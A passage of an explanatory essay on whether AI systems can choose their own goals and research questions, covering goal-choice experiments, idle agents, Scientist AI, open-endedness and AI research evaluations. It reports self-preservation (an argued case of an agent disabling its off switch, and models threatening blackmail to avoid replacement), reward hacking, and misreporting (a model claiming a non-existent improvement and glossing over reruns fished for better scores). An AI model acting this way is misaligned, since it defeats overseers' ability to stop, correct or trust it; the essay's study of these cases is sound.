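| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Variety of choices (entropy) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

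People tried everything, learned gradually and then tended to cycle through the recipes they knew, as if rehearsing. GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and brewed it for the rest of the game. Its median test score was one potion in six, the score of a player who knows one recipe. Claude always favoured the first potion on the list and usually failed to find its recipe. This preference probably explains why Claude's share of two-ingredient potions looks so similar to people's, since the first potion needed two ingredients in some versions of the game and four in others.

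Molinaro and colleagues call GPT-5's behaviour reward hacking. This seems a little harsh, because a player who thinks the point of the game is to brew potions has done well by brewing one successfully 140 times. But people had no more reason to learn the other recipes than GPT-5 did, and they learned most of them anyway.

Sceptics have to explain why Gemini was the exception. It explored nearly as widely as people did, repeated itself no more often, and had learned almost every recipe by the end. Its runs varied much less than different people's did, and it rarely worked through the possible recipes in the systematic order that many people used. Still, nobody told Gemini which potions to learn. Being a language model therefore can't explain why the others didn't spread their effort in the same way.

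Asking models to reason step by step improved their brewing more than it changed their choices. GPT-5 got 99% of its potions right and repeated the previous one 98% of the time, up from 93%. Its test score rose from 22% to 32%. Qwen's choices became more varied, with entropy rising from 0.20 to 0.73, and Gemini cycled through the recipes more than people did. Telling the models to act like the student participants also had little effect on GPT-5. Replacing potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words didn't help GPT-5 or Qwen, but Claude was far more successful with acrobatic moves.

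People played a visual game rather than a text version, which might explain some of the gap, so Molinaro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play the original game on a website, with a medium level of reasoning. It repeated its previous potion 84% of the time and scored 18% on the test. Unlike GPT-5, it tended to repeat goals and recipes whether or not they worked. The text format is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but GPT-5.4 may also have got stuck because it had trouble reading or operating the web page.

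A second game, about filling fishing nets, tested whether players would drop a goal when a better one came along. Claude switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. Gemini's behavior was close to people's, and it filled about as many nets. People lose points by holding on to a goal too long, so matching them would not always be desirable here.

All these models are now well behind the leading ones, and GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting in the main experiment. The game also offered six ready-made goals, so it tested how models choose among goals rather than invent them. The result raises a concern about OMNI but doesn't refute it, because OMNI asks a model to judge which tasks would interest another learner, and a model could do that well but still choose dull goals when playing for itself.

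### Agents without a task

Szeider's study gave 18 agents no list of options and told them they could do what they wanted. The harness ran each agent for ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note, which the harness gave back to it at the start of the next. A human operator answered the agents' messages but suggested nothing unprompted, and the agents could not run code or act on the outside world.

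Whether an agent built something, experimented on itself or philosophised depended heavily on the model. All six agents based on GPT-5 and o3 built something, and all three based on Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised. The three based on Grok 4 each did a different one of these. The consistency among the other models' runs may not reflect stable dispositions, because the researchers had set the models' randomness close to zero, which should make runs from the same prompt similar. Grok's variety is more surprising, since its randomness was set to exactly zero.

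Several of the agents kept working on what they had started. The o3 agent that invented "negative pheromones" was still working on its ant-inspired algorithm in the last of its ten cycles. By the definitions above, the project was self-chosen, because nobody had mentioned ants, and steps such as writing and checking the code were subgoals. The instruction to explore came from the prompt, so the agent was in much the same position as the child whose parent said "go and play".

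No agent asked for greater abilities, complained about its limits or tried to continue after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents ran for only ten cycles and had few means of doing anything dramatic. More fundamentally, they kept going only because the harness restarted them, since a language model produces nothing until a program calls it. A person left alone needs no such prompting, though a few lines of code are enough to remove this difference.

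Szeider also had the six models rate each agent's record for signs of experience, from 1 (none) to 10 (something like a human mind). The same record could get anything from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated it. GPT-5 and o3 gave their own records 1 on average, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave theirs 8.3. Such ratings don't help determine whether an agent cares about the goals it picks.

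### Whether systems without their own goals are safer

Some safety researchers want to build a system that only predicts, which Sutton regards as a dead end. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" trained to explain and predict the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories, with an accurate estimate of its uncertainty. The system would have no preference about what happens. Bengio's group also suggests using it to check other AI systems' actions. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a fixed limit.

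Eric Drexler had made a related case in 2019 in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expects advanced AI to take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. One of the services would be developing new services. He argues that together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do for people, and that none of them would need long-term plans of its own. If Drexler is right, AI systems without self-chosen goals would be almost as useful as systems with them, and it would be a mistake for developers to add such goals.

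The standard reply is that an AI system can be dangerous even when people assign its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a job if it keeps running, and a 20% chance that its operator will stop it first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If it disables the off switch, the chance rises to 90%. An agent that cares only about finishing will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no wish to survive and did not choose its goal. Staying on is a subgoal that helps it finish the job, just as winning a rook is a subgoal that helps a chess engine win the game.

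Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They assigned models a goal and had them handle email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with one that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to prevent the replacement, so the figure doesn't indicate how often this would happen in practice, but it does show a harmful subgoal emerging from an ordinary instruction. Some models made the threat even when the replacement would have pursued the same goal. Omohundro's argument doesn't easily explain that, because the replacement would have done the job anyway. A likelier source is training, which can leave a model with tendencies that neither the user nor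 the model chose.

Defenders of tools can answer that an agent with a narrow task, a deadline and no access to the company's email has much less scope for harmful subgoals. Drexler's services are meant to be limited in this way. A self-chosen goal would also add a danger, since people could no longer tell from an agent's instructions what it was trying to do. Neither point helps if the person giving the instructions wants to do harm.

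A system can also do damage by choosing goals for other people, and it does not need goals of its own to do so. Molinaro and colleagues cite Tessa, a chatbot that an American eating-disorders charity suspended after it suggested weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders.

The hardest problem for Bengio's and Drexler's proposals may be preventing people from turning a tool into an agent. Voyager turned GPT-4, which only answers requests, into an agent that set its own tasks, by repeatedly prompting it for the next task and carrying out the answer. Anyone with access to a sufficiently good predictor could ask it which actions would achieve some aim and then have a program perform them. The safety of such a system would therefore depend partly on who was allowed to use it this way.

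## Finding questions as well as answers

Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, in a short paper on the number of primes below a given size. He took a function that Leonhard Euler had studied, extended it to complex numbers, and found that the count of primes depends on where the function equals zero. He guessed that all the relevant zeros lie on a single line. He wrote that he had made a few brief attempts at a proof and set them aside because the paper didn't need one.

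The 2026 proof supplies what Riemann skipped. He had already chosen a problem, formed the concepts needed to state it, and judged that the zeros were worth attention. Research requires all three, and an agent might be very good at proofs but poor at all of them. Amayuelas and colleagues treat choosing what to investigate as a condition of open-ended curiosity, but an agent could meet that condition while only ever choosing dull questions.

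### A definition of open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define what it would take to keep making discoveries. A system produces a series of "artifacts", such as theorems, designs or strategies, and an observer uses the earlier ones to predict the later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if the artifacts are both novel and learnable. If ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, the two conditions are

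Novelty: for all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

E is the average over chance. These invented errors meet both conditions:

| Artifacts seen so far | Error on artifact 4 | Error on artifact 5 | Error on artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The errors rise from left to right because later artifacts are always harder to predict from the same evidence, and they fall from top to bottom because more evidence always improves the predictions.

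A television showing random noise fails the test. Once the observer has learned how often each colour appears, the images never become less predictable. A television that keeps being switched to arbitrary new channels stays novel, but watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

By the same reasoning, a finished game engine isn't open-ended either. Once a program like AlphaGo stops training, its strategy is fixed, and an observer with enough memory could eventually predict its play as well as chance allows. Hughes and colleagues do count AlphaGo as open-ended during training, because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that people could learn from. They also call it narrow, so a system can be open-ended without being general. Another DeepMind agent, AdA, practised in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, and its new abilities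 began to level off after about a month.

As far as anyone can tell, mathematics is open-ended. New theorems keep surprising mathematicians, and knowing the old ones makes the new ones easier to follow. But learnability depends on the observer's understanding and memory. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a reader who finds an article on the chain rule harder after forgetting what a derivative is. No mathematician could keep the whole Riemann proof in memory. If most new mathematics were that hard to remember, the subject could become less open-ended for people even as the number of theorems grew.

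The definition's main weakness is its treatment of interest. Hughes and colleagues leave this to the observer's choice of error measure, so whatever the observer tries to predict counts as interesting. The formula therefore can't be used to identify which theorems matter, and they acknowledge that a system exploring all of mathematics might get lost in obscure ones.

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues judged that language models were not open-ended, because the models had learned from a fixed body of text. They allowed that a model could be open-ended if developers retrain it on new data, or if it recombines ideas in its context window and something outside it checks the results. The proof searches of 2026 fit the second description well, so their judgment may no longer hold for a model working with a proof checker. They also claim only that *superhuman* intelligence requires open-endedness, reasoning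 that human society keeps inventing and a superhuman system would have to do so too. No single person keeps inventing forever, so the argument gives little support to premise 2, which concerns ordinary general intelligence.

### When a fixed goal gets in the way

Someone who poses a question usually sets a goal too, and the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that goals can block discovery. They tested this with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, and an evolutionary program bred better networks by copying the most successful ones with small random changes.

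*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains why measuring a robot's success by how close it gets to the finish doesn't work. The maze has dead ends near the finish. A robot that drives into one may stop a short distance from the finish, behind a wall, while a robot on the right route must first move away from the finish. So the program discards the second robot and breeds from the first.

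Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the finish and rewards robots for ending up where others have not:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

Here d₁ to d_k are the distances from the robot's stopping place to the k nearest stopping places of other robots, including some from earlier generations. With k = 3, a robot that stops in a crowded dead end, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from its neighbours, scores 0.2. One that stops in an empty corridor, at distances of 1, 2 and 3, scores 2.

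*Abandoning Objectives* (2011) reports that in the harder of its two mazes, rewarding closeness to the finish succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 39. Other researchers later built even more deceptive mazes. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that in the worst of them, rewarding closeness to the finish succeeded in none of 100 runs, novelty search in 48, and a variant that rewards unexpected behaviour in 67. Random search also failed every time, so randomness alone doesn't explain the advantage.

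A maze suits novelty search because a robot soon runs out of new places to go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep earning rewards by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search lost most of its advantage. Mathematics poses a similar problem because it has a great many new statements that are of no interest.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against the strongest version of their argument, since Alpöge and Claude pursued one fixed objective for months and reached it. But it fits a weaker version, because Alpöge and Claude relied on more than 150 years of mathematics by people who mostly had other aims, and on a Lean library whose contributors wanted to formalise mathematics in general. That work had to be done before anyone knew this proof would need it.

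### Problems, concepts and understanding

Part of Frank's case against AI mathematics is that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of everyone's work on them. Frank argues that AI depends on people even more outside mathematics, because scientists can't derive planets, living things or societies from axioms and have to encounter them before they can ask anything about them. Frank adds that AI can help design experiments but can't foresee what new and clever ones will reveal. Human scientists also run experiments because they can't foresee the results.

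In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) questions whether proofs were ever the purpose of mathematics, quoting the late geometer Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." Bessis's own example is Theorem 0.5 in one of his old preprints. The theorem was easy to state exactly and to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Two of those definitions mattered more than the theorem, and other mathematicians took them up in a 700-page book. An open letter from leading mathematicians, which Frank quotes, similarly calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

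One reply is that most human researchers also work on problems they didn't come up with. A doctoral student usually gets a topic from a supervisor, and none of the mathematicians who spent their careers on the Riemann hypothesis had posed it. If being given the question disqualified Claude, it would disqualify them too. This answers the claim that AI results don't count as real research, but not the narrower claim that nobody has seen AI come up with a question as Riemann did.

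A second reply is that hard proofs often force people to invent concepts. Évariste Galois was working on an existing question, which equations have solutions in terms of roots, and answering it led him to the idea of a group, now basic to algebra. Bessis likewise used one of his definitions as the "magic ingredient" in settling a conjecture that was already a classic, so his proof combined the skill he values with the skill he thinks overrated.

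It is harder to say whether AI proofs contain concepts of this kind. Moshkovitz called the construction at the centre of the Unique Games proof "alien craziness", which at least suggests something unfamiliar. A concept shows its value when other people use it for something else, as they did with groups and with Bessis's definitions, and the proofs of 2026 are too recent for that. People can also extract the understanding afterwards, as Tao set out to do in the note on the Jacobian counterexample, though in that case a person supplied the clarity.

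### Questions that machines have posed

Machines have been posing questions for about 50 years. Häggström's colleague said that no AI had ever come up with one to rival the Riemann hypothesis, but hardly any person has either.

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described AM, a program that began with 115 elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb for what to try next and what counts as interesting. It arrived at the natural numbers, then primes, then Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. People had known all of this for centuries, and critics later doubted that Lenat's account matched what the program could do by itself. AM also stopped making progress, as AdA did later, because its rules suited the concepts it started with and were little use for the ones it had made.

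Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, generated new mathematical questions. It looked for inequalities between properties of graphs, which are networks of points and links. Its mature version kept an inequality only if it held for every graph in its collection and, for at least one of those graphs, gave a tighter limit than all the earlier conjectures. One of its conjectures is that the average distance between points is never more than the largest number of points with no direct links among them. In a chain of three points, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the average is 1.33. The limit is 2, because the two end points have no direct link. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

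Graffiti had no information about why average distance matters, and Fajtlowicz chose the properties it compared. But its filter is a crude form of judgement about what matters, and it worked well enough for good mathematicians to spend time on the results. AutoDiscovery now picks its own hypotheses from datasets that people provide, and one of Szeider's idle agents proposed a research project about ants. So the claim that AI never poses questions is false if taken literally. The remaining claim is about the quality of those questions, and it will take years to settle because the importance of a question often becomes clear slowly.

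### Inventing a training method

Researchers can study concept formation without waiting decades by testing a model against a discovery that people have made but the model has not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The group asked each of two models to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing method for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's first training on text. It compared the results with a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

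Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide when to stop. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower. At equal training time the figure was 15%, and Sol seems to have reached it by copying methods it already knew. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

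Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the human paper. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Neither fully matched the paper, so a shortage of ideas can't fully explain the gap.

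The comparison sets a high bar for the models. Epoch AI chose a human method because it had worked, and most researchers who tried to beat a strong baseline in a few weeks would also fail. The result shows that these models couldn't reliably produce a good invention on demand, but it doesn't show how far they are from an ordinary researcher.

### Answering an open question

Epoch AI's task had a score to improve, but many research questions have no such score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) designed "shadow evaluations" for these questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* An agent receives the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review what the agent produces.

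They used two questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect shifts in the data reaching a model that makes predictions from tables. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments.

| Reviewers' score | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
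| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

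The reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own starting hypotheses, so originality was not the worst problem. Kirgis and colleagues trace the failure to how the agents pursued these hypotheses. The agents began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, rejected it and moved on to something weaker. The personas agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods, but after five hours it had some basic positive results from the first and dropped the other two. The researchers had seen this habit in trial runs and told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but a second agent could waive the rule. In bandit experiments, models also tended to settle too early on the first option that looked good.

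The agents were also bad at judging which criticisms mattered. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This copy never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and the AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But the AI reviewers listed fatal faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

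Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the drafts, and they had spent several months answering the same questions in their own way. The tests did not compare the AI with a capable outsider given six days, whose paper might also have been rejected. A repeat of one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, which makes a fault in one model or harness less likely. The strongest models of December are newer than either model tested. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team plans to keep running such tests, partly to find out how quickly better training and software can overcome these weaknesses.

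### Research ideas before and after testing

Two studies from Stanford separate the quality of ideas from the quality of the work that follows. In the first, published in 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in language technology. Some wrote research proposals, and others scored these alongside proposals written by a language model, without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84.

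The model was less inventive than that sounds, because only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the researchers had it generate on a topic were distinct. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, its ideas were novel at first but then stopped being novel.

The second study, in 2025, had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea. Each spent over 100 hours on the work and wrote up the results as a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The model's early lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

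People did the work in every case, so poor execution by an AI can't explain the drop. The model's proposals looked better than they turned out to be, perhaps because it had learned what reviewers like to read without learning what tends to work. The model was from 2024, and newer ones may have better judgement. But the agents in the shadow evaluations showed a similar weakness. They made reasonable plans but judged poorly which ones deserved more effort.

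### Research with a score

AI does much better at research when a program can score each attempt. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs and has a language model propose changes to the best ones. It then runs the changed programs and keeps those that score well. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method that had stood since 1969. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes AlphaEvolve's developers as saying that it can study large classes of problems "without requiring extensive expert supervision for each new problem". People still have to write the scoring program, and in doing so they decide what counts as progress.

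Models differ in how inventive they are even when the goal is fixed. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy in the least time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings, while Claude Fable 5 added new ideas. Fable 5 failed Epoch AI's test, but this contest gave it quick feedback and a modest target, and probably left more easy improvements to find.

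The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026), comes closer to choosing its own questions. It thinks up ideas, runs experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. In one mode it works within a topic and code that people supply, and in another it searches more freely. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the team had entered three manuscripts. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so about two out of three typical manuscripts would have been accepted.

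Progress on tasks with clear goals can speed up research even if AI contributes no judgement about its direction. In November, the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal data from the company. METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

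### The 1911 test and ARC-AGI-4

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of discovery whose results would be much harder to dismiss. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported the proposal in October 2026.

Physicists know the right answer, so they could easily recognise a correct derivation. The test would be difficult to run fairly, because there is far less text from before 1911 than developers train on today, and a single later edition or editor's footnote could reveal the theory. Researchers would also learn little from a failure, since nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed too.

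The test is a better measure of whether a system can form concepts than of whether it can choose questions. By 1911 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and the mathematics of curved spaces existed. An examiner who asked the system for a better theory of gravity would be giving it a problem that Einstein had partly worked out. In a stricter version, the examiner would give the system all the physics of the time and ask what most needed explaining.

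The next test from the ARC Prize Foundation, ARC-AGI-4, is supposed to measure open-ended innovation, but it is not public yet. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reported that there was no official release material. The test's designers will have to decide how to score answers they haven't thought of. If they fix the right answers in advance, as they did for the games, they will again be testing whether an agent can discover somebody else's goal. Human judges would avoid that problem, but the Stanford studies suggest that judges can overrate an idea until somebody has tried it.

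### When people supply the questions

If AI can answer almost anything and people are good at asking, AI's inability to find its own questions might not matter much. A person can supply a question in one sentence. *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes an account of Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, telling Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and leaving the mathematical choices to the model. With a vaguer instruction, the model has to choose more for itself. Anthropic's engineers gave its Mythos model a vaguer one than Sumner's, essentially asking it to find a security flaw in a program, so it had to decide where to look and what to suspect.

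Some companies say that AI already makes most of the decisions about the direction of their research. Anthropic said in June that people make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. It also said that Claude handles the incremental work between major changes of approach, which leaves the major changes to people. The number of decisions is a poor measure of their importance, since one decision to drop a line of research can matter more than many decisions about how to pursue it.

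A simple formula shows how much the human part can slow things down. Suppose people need a share h of the time in a project for choosing questions and judging results, and AI does everything else s times faster than before. The whole project then speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

| Human share of the original time | Speed-up if AI does the rest 100 times faster |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50 |
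| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 3 |

Mathematics with a proof checker is probably near the top of the table. People have already posed the questions, and Lean can check much of the work, so for a while it makes little practical difference whether the machine could have thought of the questions itself. Experimental science is lower down, and AI as Normal Technology notes that computing power and the need for real-world data could also hold it back.

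The formula leaves out the hundreds of smaller questions within a research project, such as whether a dataset is large enough or a disappointing result deserves a second look. Nobody can supply them all in advance, which is a weakness of the arrangement. The agents in the shadow evaluations received excellent questions from the people who knew those questions best, but made mistakes on the smaller ones. A supervisor who answered all of those would be doing much of the research.

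The supply of large questions could shrink too. In six months, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of djbinder's 100 most-mentioned open problems, a list that took generations to build. New problems tend to come from people who understand why the old ones turned out as they did. If nobody can follow the proofs, mathematicians will have less to build new questions on, unless AI systems learn to explain their proofs or pose new questions themselves.
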